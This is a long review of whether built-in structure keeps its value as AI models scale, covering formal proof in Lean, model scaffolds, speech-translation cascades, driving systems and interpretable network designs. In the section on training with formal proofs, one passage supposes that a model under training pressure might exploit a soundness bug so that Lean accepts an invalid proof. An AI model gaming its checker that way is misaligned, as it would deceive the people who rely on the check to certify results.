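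The same seems to be true of research. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that only about 45% came with any Lean code. By mid-November, OpenAI had retracted three of the papers without Lean code, less than 1% of that group, because of a sign error. However, mathematicians had had only about a month to look for mistakes, and a model may have used Lean while working on a paper that contains none. Still, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who specialize in formal proof, describe AI as "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026).

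### Training on formal proofs

There is less evidence on training. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's method. According to Nature Asia (2025), the system translated 80 million mathematical statements into Lean, then learned to prove them through reinforcement learning.

Lean removes two of DeepSeek's objections to step rewards, because the language defines what a step is and its kernel checks each one for validity without human labels. Translation errors also do less damage here than in LeanPRM, because a mistranslated statement is still a mathematical statement that a model can learn from proving. Reward hacking is harder too, but still possible. Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept an invalid proof, and a model under enough training pressure might find another.

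DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a learned verifier can be good enough for Olympiad problems. A verifier that gives an exact reward could become more valuable on research problems, where even experts struggle to judge a proof. Testing this would require training the same models, at several sizes, with each kind of verifier and the same compute.

### Certifying results

Lean has become more valuable for certifying results because models can now write proofs faster than people can check them. Models have also made certification much faster. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days, working largely autonomously, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

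Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been working on a formal proof for years, compiled and checked the 13.4 million lines of code. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" new from the result, since nearly all of them already trusted the original proof, but that it shows what automatic formalisation can do.

The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, was a better test of what certification can add. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, or about 2,900 lines per page. They found an error in the published proof of one important part, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, although the theorem itself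 is true, as Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026). Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided the error by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

AI systems also certify their own discoveries. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, settled a long-open question about quantum computers. The proof, which comes with a complete version in Lean, rules out very large quantum speed-ups on yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), who proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, recalls an attempted proof from 2019 that turned out to be wrong, the kind of mistake a certificate guards against. Two weeks after PSI's announcement, the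 mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) puts the accompanying Lean code at 17.4 million lines.

Better models have made some of the structure around them unnecessary. Anthropic's first Fermat proof relied on Prove2Me, a specialised formalisation platform. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running a newer model reproduced the result using general tools and a shared database instead of Prove2Me, though they still needed Lean.

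### Reading the statement

A person who trusts Lean's kernel doesn't have to read a proof, but still has to read the statement it proves. Buzzard gives the example of a short line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Larger theorems are harder to read. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the 26 exceptional cases, the sporadic groups. But the definitions make up only about one in 7,700 lines of the whole, so Lean has reduced the reading to an amount a few experts could manage. Buzzard considers the successful proof the best evidence so far that the definitions are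 right.

Buzzard found that the Lean code leaves out the main result for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than that. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formalisations, carries a warning that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

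### Correct proofs that nobody understands

A proof can pass every check without helping anyone understand why the theorem is true. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, with a certificate from Lean. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help".

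This may change once people have had time to study the proofs. But Lean's kernel accepts valid proofs whether or not they are clear, so training a model only to pass that check does not reward clarity.

Avigad and colleagues support formalising mathematics on a large scale but warn that doing it badly and in a hurry would probably cause lasting damage. Buzzard is still working on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, partly to create a document in which people can explore the modern argument. He doubts that Anthropic will make such a document.

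## Do hand-designed modules and workflows keep their lead?

Hand-designed modular systems and workflows divide up the work in advance, whereas a proof checker judges work that a model has already done. These systems have often outperformed end-to-end models, but most of their leads have shrunk, and some did not come from the division of work. In scaffolds for language models, instructions about how to think have lost the most value, while tools, stored results and exact checks have kept more of their value.

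### Questions about pictures

Learning a neural module network's modules and programs together is difficult. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) avoids the problem by training neither. For each question, OpenAI's Codex writes a Python program that calls existing models, including an object detector, a depth estimator and a model that matches pictures with descriptions. A program that counts black cats works much like the earlier dog-counting program, and a person can read it and look at each region the detector marked as a cat.

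One of ViperGPT's modules, BLIP-2, is an end-to-end model that can also answer whole questions alone. In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) investigated how much the structure around BLIP-2 contributed. Surís and colleagues had selected different modules for each benchmark, and ViperGPT's published scores on the GQA and OK-VQA benchmarks averaged 8.7 points above BLIP-2's. When Khandelwal and colleagues made every module available for every question, ViperGPT averaged 0.8 points below BLIP-2.

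That drop probably overstates the effect of selecting modules. The 8.7-point figure comes from comparing ViperGPT's published scores with a new run of BLIP-2, which scored lower than BLIP-2's published results. Using published scores for both, the gain was 4.7 points. Khandelwal and colleagues also had no access to the original prompts for each benchmark, so their version of ViperGPT may have differed in other ways.

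They then scored several designs with a language model as judge, which accepts correct answers even when they are worded differently. The two multiple-choice tests used ordinary accuracy.

| System | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA | A-OKVQA, multiple choice | ScienceQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 51.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| ViperGPT, all modules | 52.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 52.9 | 36.0 |
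| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 44.9 | 43.1 | 33.2 |
| Follow-up questions in English | 47.7 | 45.1 | 55.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 |

ViperGPT had a large lead only on the multiple-choice version of A-OKVQA, where BLIP-2 did little better than guessing among four options. The programs may not be the reason for this lead, because ViperGPT used a second language model to match its answer to the closest option, while BLIP-2 chose the option it rated most probable.

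In the last row of the table, a language model generates follow-up questions for BLIP-2 in plain English, one at a time, and then answers the original question. This method did much better than ViperGPT on multiple choice and worse on the other tests. Breaking up a question can help even without Python, at least when the question needs little exact calculation. Also, 18% of ViperGPT's programs for ScienceQA crashed.

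ViperGPT kept most of its accuracy without BLIP-2 because other modules could partly replace it. But end-to-end models soon improved. LLaVA-1.5, released later in 2023, scored about 63% on GQA, compared with ViperGPT's published 48.1%, although LLaVA-1.5 had trained on GQA questions. A fair test of the structure today would compare a current image model used alone with the same model used as a module.

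### Transcribing before translating

Speech translation traditionally uses a cascade, in which one model transcribes the speech and another translates the transcript. People can read the transcript and correct it. A direct system translates speech into text in another language without first transcribing it. Many recent direct systems are speech language models, which connect an audio encoder to a large language model.

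Errors add up in a speech translation cascade. If the transcriber garbles 5% of sentences and the translator gets 10% of the correct transcripts wrong, about 14.5% of the translations fail. If the transcriber garbles 40%, the failure rate is 46%, and even a perfect translator would only lower it to 40%. The transcript also loses the speaker's tone. However, developers can train each part of a cascade on plentiful data, while recordings paired with translations are scarce.

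*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert et al., 2025) compared 12 cascades with 10 direct systems, six of them speech language models. All the models had fewer than 32 billion parameters. The scores below are automatic estimates of translation quality, and the averages cover seven general tests. When two systems differ by 2 points, people agree with the ranking about 90% of the time.

| System | Type | Average score | YouTube clips with background noise |
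|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper + Aya | Cascade | 85.2 | 66.2 |
| Seamless + Aya | Cascade | 81.9 | 36.6 |
| Seamless | Direct | 76.5 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Speech language model | 73.5 | 38.0 |
| Voxtral | Speech language model | 85.2 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Speech language model | 86.6 | 66.3 |

The Whisper + Aya cascade led Qwen2-Audio by 11.7 points but trailed Qwen3-Omni, which is both newer and larger, by 1.4. Papi and colleagues still consider cascades the most reliable choice overall because the other four speech language models fell well short of the best cascades.

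*MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes a modular cascade built for an annual competition. Its developers chose a cascade partly because cascades had performed best the year before. They also hope to learn which components would suit a future speech language model, which may replace the cascade.

Direct systems can already outperform cascades where transcription is poor. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 and a direct model with extra training both beat a cascade at speech-to-text translation between Nigerian languages and English. *Ti-Audio* (2026) reports a similar result for Tibetan. These results are somewhat surprising because direct systems are supposed to need more data, but transcription errors can evidently outweigh that disadvantage.

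If the output also has to be speech, the ranking depends on the measure. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), Qwen3-Omni produced the best translated text and the most natural speech, with a naturalness score of 4.32 against 2.66 for the better of two cascades. But a cascade came first when the researchers scored transcripts of the spoken output. This cascade used Voxtral to turn speech directly into translated text and a separate model to read that text aloud, so it was partly a direct system.

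Some direct models may have learned to work like cascades internally. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech language models with cascades built on the same underlying language model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its matching cascade, and tests of its internal state showed that it relied on a representation of the text. It therefore seems to have kept the structure of a cascade without producing a transcript that people could read. Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently. The models retained information about tone but made little use of it, and cascades did better in background noise.

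A readable boundary between modules still helps locate faults. Papi and colleagues tested whether translations were more accurate for sentences about men than for sentences about women. With Whisper as the transcriber, the gap was 26.1% when Gemma 3 translated and −3.9% when Tower+ did. Replacing Whisper with Seamless barely changed either figure, so the bias came from the translator. Qwen3-Omni had a smaller gap than the Gemma 3 pipeline, at 12.2%, but it has no separate transcriber to swap, so the same test could not be run on it.

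### Driving systems

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines both approaches. The company said in 2025 that its system's main components exchange embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers that people cannot read directly. Engineers can train these components jointly by passing error signals through the whole system. The system also outputs objects and road features that people can inspect, such as cyclists and lane boundaries, and a separate layer checks the car's proposed path. Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their systems as end-to-end.

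Waymo's readable outputs support checks and simulation, but they may omit some of the information that determined the car's path. If the planning component also receives embeddings, it could react to a cyclist missing from the readable list of objects, or ignore one on it. Only tests could show how accurately the list reflects what the planning component used.

Differences in crash rates may not come from the designs, because the fleets also differ in sensors, maps, human supervision and where they drive. For example, two equally safe fleets might both have 3 injury crashes per million miles on busy streets and 0.5 on motorways. If one does 80% of its driving on busy streets and the other does 20%, their overall rates will be 2.5 and 1.0 injury crashes per million miles. Adjusting for road type would remove this difference, but not the effect of an extra sensor or a more cautious driving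 policy.

To isolate the effect of the design, a company would have to keep the vehicle, sensors and training data the same and change only what the planning component receives. One version would get the readable objects, another the embeddings, and a third both. The company could train each version at several scales and compare them in simulation before driving any on a road.

### Coding with another model's plan

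Scaffolds can prescribe how a language model reasons as well as which tools it uses. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models written guidance before the models wrote code. In one method, GPT-5-Mini broke the problem into subtasks and planned their order. In another, DeepSeek-R1 supplied long reasoning with self-correction. The table shows the average share of problems solved on the first attempt across six sets of Python problems.

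| Model | No guidance | Gain from plans (points) | Gain from R1's reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45.7% | 9.5 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 43.6% | 6.2 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 56.8% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 56.9% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion | 60.0% | 1.6 | −0.1 |

The paper's text attributes GPT-5's 1.45-point gain to the plans, but the scores show that it came from R1's reasoning, as did GPT-3.5's 12.65-point gain. For GPT-3.5 and the smallest Qwen model, the paper also swaps the average for no guidance with the average for a "think step by step" prompt. The table uses averages recalculated from the individual scores.

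The gain is smaller for the stronger model in all three families. A ceiling effect does not explain this, at least for the OpenAI models, because the ratio of error rates with R1's reasoning also falls, from 1.30 for GPT-3.5 to 1.04 for GPT-5.

But these figures are poor evidence about structure itself, because the guidance came from other models. R1 is far more capable than GPT-3.5 and may have solved many of the problems for it, whereas GPT-5 received plans from a smaller related model. The results may therefore mostly reflect the difference in ability between the model giving guidance and the model writing the code. With a "think step by step" prompt instead, the models' average accuracy fell by about 2 points.

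GPT-5 did benefit from plans on MHPP, the benchmark of specially written hard problems, solving 143 of the 210 problems with plans and 120 without. This 11-point gain is smaller than GPT-3.5's 29-point gain, but it shows that an average over mostly easier problems can hide a remaining benefit. On a separate test in 12 programming languages, guidance from the other models lowered GPT-5's score by 1.5 to 2.2 points.

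### Scaffolds for weaker and stronger models

People no longer have to write scaffolds themselves. In Qian, Zhao and colleagues' *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong "builder" models wrote scaffolds for weaker "target" models. The tasks came from four benchmarks about what characters know, believe and want. Each builder received 195 examples with answers and could write any mixture of prompts, rules and code. The researchers ran this process 72 times, testing each finished scaffold on 3,900 questions.

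Five of the builders worked with both target models. On average, their scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 26 points, from 48.8% to 75.0%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 11 points, from 76.1% to 87.1%. However, the proportional reduction in errors was similar, at roughly half for both models.

The individual benchmarks give a clearer answer:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini alone | With scaffold | Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | With scaffold |
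|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% | 89% | 49% | 92% |
| Hi-ToM | 57% | 73% | 82% | 77% |
| MMToM-QA | 41% | 70% | 75% | 84% |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% | 71% | 98% | 96% |

Nearly all of Gemini's improvement came from BigToM, but Gemini was not the stronger model on that benchmark, since both models started at about 50%. On the other three benchmarks together, the scaffolds reduced GPT-5.4-mini's errors by a factor of 1.8 but Gemini's by only about 1.05. They lowered Gemini's score in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, and never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's. The scaffolds therefore helped less as the target model improved, and sometimes hurt.

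Qian and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.75 between a model's room for improvement and its gain. Part of the correlation is automatic, because if a scaffold brought every model to 90%, the model that started lowest would gain most, even if the scaffold never used the model. In one run that came close to this, rules and code answered practically all the questions and scored 87.9%, so the choice of target model made almost no difference.

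A scaffold designed by people had a similar effect, bringing GPT-5.4-mini to 93.9% and Gemini to 94.1%, although they had started 27 points apart. Much of the structure evidently replaced the model's reasoning. Such a scaffold can be cheap to run and easy to inspect, but it depends on regular patterns in the questions. BigToM has many, because most answers depend on whether a character saw something change. The scaffolds did worst on chains of beliefs about beliefs and on guessing a character's goals from ambiguous actions.

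### Repeating what a model already does

Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, tested whether prescribing how to think can interfere with a model trained to reason. Singh compared GPT-4.1-mini, an ordinary model, with GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, on questions about two firms that choose where to locate and what to charge. GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 0 to 10.

| Instruction | Change for GPT-4.1-mini | Change for GPT-5-mini |
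|---|---|---|
| Commit to a framework before solving | +0.21 | −0.63 |
| Find and resolve contradictions | −0.27 | −0.76 |
| State principles, then predict, then decide | −0.40 | +0.31 |
| Argue against the answer, then defend or revise it | −0.57 | −1.47 |

Singh concludes that a scaffold should supply what a model lacks, not duplicate what it already does. In Singh's explanation, GPT-5-mini already deliberates, so committing to a framework first may have disrupted that process, while the three phases helped organise it. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results. Both instructions ask the model to state its approach early, and it is not obvious in advance that only one would duplicate its reasoning.

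The experiment is also small, with two models from one company and eight questions, and it compares types of training more than scale. Still, adding self-criticism as a check hurt both models' performance, most of all on questions they had answered well without it.

Small models can show the opposite trend. *AstroMind* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to work out why a spacecraft had manoeuvred. Structured prompts helped every 8-billion-parameter model tested, and helped more when the model was better at tracking physical constraints. The gain from a workflow could therefore rise with ability before it falls, as the gain from writing programs did for the text-davinci models.

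Teams of agents follow a similar pattern. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 configurations, using the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, which divides into independent parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39–70% worse. Once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tended to help little or make results worse.

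### Separating structure from extra tokens

In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) controlled for the extra computation that a workflow usually adds. They divided each of a million mathematical solutions into blocks of working, had a larger model add a short conclusion after each block, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the result. For the control, they replaced every token of the conclusions with a meaningless placeholder, so the length stayed the same.

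The average score on seven benchmarks was 71.0 with ordinary training, 72.2 with the placeholders, and 73.6 with the real conclusions. Almost half of the gain therefore appeared even when the conclusions had no content.

The difference between the real conclusions and the placeholders is less certain than it looks. Two-thirds of it comes from two problems on AIME 2024, which has only 30. The placeholders did better on two of the other benchmarks. The real conclusions also contained the larger model's judgement of what mattered, so even this control does not completely isolate the effect of structure. Researchers could still use the same method on models of several sizes to test whether the content of the conclusions matters less as models grow.

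### Which parts last

Qian and colleagues' comparison of 57 scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini suggests that telling the model to reason step by step adds little. Scaffolds that did so scored 76.5% on average, and those that did not scored 75.8%. Scaffolds that put the relevant facts into a fixed form scored 5.5 points higher than the rest, and those with rules for negative questions scored 9.0 points higher. These are only correlations, and the differences may come partly from other helpful techniques that good builders used in the same scaffolds.

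Even the best models need an interface to run programs or read files, but a simple one may be enough. In early 2026 METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, compared Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent with its own simpler scaffolds and found no clear advantage for either product. This weakens Marcus's claim that the symbolic code in Claude Code explains its success, although METR's scaffolds also gave the models tools. Both products are also meant for working with people, which METR's tests of independent work would not measure.

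Stored notes should remain useful for tasks that produce more text than a model can handle at once, but they can hurt performance if they leave out something important. When Sarwar and colleagues deleted each block of working and kept only its conclusion, they saved about 85% of the space, but the average score fell from 73.6 to 67.2. A larger model might write better notes and might also be able to keep more of the original text. The agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem dropped a specialised platform but still shared a database.

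Checks stay useful longest when they give the model information it does not have. A failed software test or a rejection by Lean is new evidence, while a request to reconsider may only make a model doubt a correct answer. In Qian and colleagues' study, the seven scaffolds with an extra verification pass scored almost 10 points lower than the others, but seven is a small sample, and weaker builders may have been more likely to add that pass.

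The most durable parts therefore seem to be those where a model exchanges information with something else. Many of these exchanges are easy to read today because the tools were made for people or for ordinary software. Exchanges between AI systems could become harder to read if the systems pass each other embeddings, as Waymo's components do.

### Testing each part separately

A decisive experiment would take one family of open-weight models in five sizes and give every model the same basic tools. Researchers would then test every combination of four additions: prescribed thinking steps, stored notes, exact checks and a division of work between several agents. That makes 16 combinations for each size, or 80 in all, each with the same token budget.

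Testing every combination uses the data efficiently because each addition is included in half of all attempts. At about 50% accuracy, a 3-point effect would be three times its standard error with roughly 5,000 attempts that include the addition and 5,000 that don't. If the attempts were independent, about 625 tasks would provide that many at each model size.

The experiment would need two kinds of scaffold, one left as its designers tuned it for the smallest model and one retuned with equal effort for each model size. If only the unchanged scaffold lost its value, the problem would be outdated instructions rather than structure itself. As in the proposed test of code execution, some tasks should be hard even for the largest model.

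The sceptics would be right about prescribed steps if these stopped helping even on the hardest tasks and with fresh tuning. A steady compute-equivalent gain from notes and exact checks would mean that those parts complement scale. To test whether the useful parts were still readable, the same people could also try to find planted errors in the records from each model size.

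## Networks built to be readable inside

Written reasoning gives a model more computation, and tools and proof checkers give it results from outside. Making a network's internals readable provides neither, so it is a fairly clean test of whether readability itself improves performance. So far, there is no sign that it does. Both main designs seem to carry some penalty, and the best evidence that built-in structure keeps its value at scale comes from networks that are no easier to read than ordinary ones.

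A network doesn't process the labels that researchers attach to its internal features, so an earlier result with Codex may not carry over to them. Codex solved more problems when its programs had meaningful variable names, but it processed those names directly, using what it had learned from human text.

### From input to concepts to answer

A concept bottleneck makes a network's prediction pass through a layer of concepts that people have named. An invented spam filter might work like this:

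1. The first part of the network reads an email and scores each concept from 0 to 1. It gives "asks for money" 0.9, "misspelt sender" 0.8 and "known contact" 0.1.
2. The second part multiplies these scores by weights of 2, 1 and −3 and adds the products, which gives 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 2.3.
3. The filter blocks the email because the total is above 1.

A person who recognises the sender can change the last score to 1. The total drops to −0.4, and the filter lets the email through. To train such a network, developers need labels for the concepts as well as the answers.

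These networks lose accuracy when their concepts leave out useful information. For example, if most spam arrives at night, a spam filter can't use that fact unless somebody has made arrival time one of its concepts.

A network can get around this by leaking information through the concepts it does have. It might learn to score "asks for money" at 0.90 for daytime emails and 0.93 for otherwise identical ones sent at night. The second part of the network could then use the time of day, which might improve accuracy, but the score would no longer reflect only whether an email asks for money. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would block this particular leak but also discard real uncertainty.

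### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest model in this family, Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion model that fills in blocks of masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right.

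Just before the output, Steerling represents its internal vector as a sum of three parts. The first comes from 33,732 concepts that the company named, the second comes from about 101,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, and the third is the residual. The last step is linear, so the score for each possible token is exactly the sum of three contributions, one from each part. People can therefore see which concepts raised a token's score, but not how the earlier layers computed those concepts.

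The residual lets information bypass the concepts. The researchers tried removing it in a smaller model, but performance fell enough that they kept it. This is the most direct evidence in their report that strict readability reduces performance.

The reported share of Steerling's predictions that comes from concepts, about 88%, overstates how much people can read because it includes the unnamed concepts. The calculation also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If the named concepts contribute +5, the unnamed ones −5 and the residual +1, the concepts' share is 10/11, or 91%, even though the two groups of concepts cancel out and the whole final score comes from the residual.

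The names are reasonably good. Annotators saw lists of words typical of a concept, without its name, and rated the words as a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses. They generally preferred the company's machine-written names to names other people had suggested.

### Does Steerling's recipe make larger models more readable?

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) claims that it does. The company trained left-to-right and diffusion models, with and without the concept layer, on the same data. It says the training compute spanned three orders of magnitude, but the budgets it lists run from 6 × 10^18 to 3.1 × 10^20 operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling used about 250 times the largest of these budgets.

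With more compute, the small models detected concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual, and their named and unnamed concepts overlapped less. The tokens that each concept promoted also matched its name better, as scored by another language model. Extra parameters mainly improved detection and reduced overlap, while extra data mainly improved the match to names.

During Steerling's main training run, the concepts' share of predictions rose from 62% to 85%, but the other three measures improved early and then got worse. Overlap rose sharply in the final third of the run. Madsen and colleagues blame this partly on their training schedule, and further training brought the overlap score down from 1.91 to 1.55. Training the model to follow instructions then raised it to 2.86.

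The company says the overlap score of 1.55 beat its forecast of 2.16, which came from a formula based on total compute. A second formula, which treats parameters and data separately and fits the small models better, had predicted 0.62, so by that formula the score was worse than expected.

The four measures apply only to models with a concept layer, so they can show that the layer works more as intended in larger models, but not that a large Steerling is easier to understand than a large ordinary model.

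### What the concept layer costs

The fitted curves in an earlier Guide Labs post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, don't quite support its description of interpretability as a "fixed tax" on performance. For left-to-right models, loss scaled as compute to the power −0.060 without the concept layer and −0.070 with it, so the curves, taken literally, would eventually put the readable models ahead.

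Madsen and colleagues don't claim this, and they have a good explanation for the steeper curve. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling's. The smallest readable models therefore waste much of their capacity, and part of the improvement with scale comes from wasting a smaller share of it. This is a good reason to expect the overhead to shrink, but it doesn't show how much performance a large model loses because of the constraint.

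The obvious way to find out would be to compare Steerling with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the concept layer. The company instead compares it with other organisations' open models, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute:

| Model | Average before instruction training (7 tests) | Average after (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
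| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's average is about 11% below that of the other models before instruction training and 26% below afterwards. The difference in compute or differences in data could explain much of this. The comparison suggests that a readable model can perform respectably for the compute used to train it, but it can't measure how much performance a model loses by being readable.

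### Changing a concept to change the answer

Readability might still improve performance indirectly, if people could correct a model by adjusting its concepts. In Guide Labs' own test on an early version of Steerling, strengthening a concept inside the model made it show up more strongly in the text than prompting did (1.07 out of 2, against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). After extra training, the combined score for strengthening concepts rose to 1.15, about what prompting had scored on the early version.

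The only outside test found for this report was discouraging. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Steerling could spot patients who needed urgent attention. Among the cases a doctor wrote for the study, it caught 47 hazards and missed 85. Suppressing the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard corrected 17 of the misses but made the model miss 25 hazards it had caught. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones, so choosing relevant concepts made no clear difference.

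Basu and colleagues suggest that the concepts barely affect the model, citing among other evidence that 99.92% of the concept scores were close to zero. That figure is weak evidence because Steerling lets at most 32 named concepts act at each position, so most scores should be near zero even if the concepts work perfectly. The remaining 0.08% amounts to about 27 concepts, which is consistent with that limit.

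The study also calls the library medical, although Guide Labs built it from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing. The study changed the scores in the concept layer directly, whereas the company's method adds a concept's direction in several earlier layers. Another method might have worked better. Still, changing a sensibly named concept evidently doesn't always fix a mistake.

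### Removing most of the connections

Weight-sparse transformers instead make the network's connections simple enough to trace. Ordinary networks are hard to read partly because they store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, an essay on readable designs, describes this as efficient compression. If so, forcing features apart will use up capacity. The essay also raises a more hopeful possibility, that the concepts most useful to a model are largely the ones people find meaningful.

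In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested the approach at OpenAI on models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of connected components) that could do it, while holding everything outside the circuit at its average value. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

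The circuit for closing strings has only 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

Another circuit estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a new failure is better evidence that researchers understand a model than finding a small circuit alone.

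If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and is more capable. Its nonzero weights can be in more places, and each neuron has fewer connections.

This is encouraging, but sparse models are still far less efficient than ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much training and inference compute for the same capability, a compute-equivalent gain of 0.001 to 0.01. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to close it. Keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is also unsolved.

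A more practical use of sparse models may be to explain ordinary ones. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with learned translations between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The ordinary model keeps its performance, but the explanation is only as good as the translation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many of a sparse model's remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

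### Symmetry without readability

Equivariance is a built-in symmetry, such as the rotational symmetry of the force-field networks discussed earlier. If *g* is a rotation and *f* is the network, then f(g·x) = g·f(x) for any input *x*. The network doesn't have to learn this symmetry from examples, but its internal numbers are no easier to interpret, so its performance at scale is evidence about structure without readability.

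Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, made the cleanest comparison of full scaling curves. They trained an ordinary transformer and a similar equivariant one to predict how colliding solid objects would move. With training compute C between 10^16 and 10^19 operations, the best achievable losses were:

- ordinary transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268
- equivariant transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236

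The equivariant network's loss was about half the ordinary one's throughout. Based on these curves, the ordinary network would need about 21 times as much compute to match it at C = 10^16 and about 9 times as much at 10^19. If the curves continued unchanged, they would cross near 10^27. But the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the data are also consistent with a lead that never shrinks.

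When data was scarce, training the ordinary network on randomly rotated and shifted examples over thousands of passes made it as data-efficient as the structured one. This did not help when every example was new, so it doesn't remove the structured network's lead in compute. That lead might still disappear in practice, because Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time.

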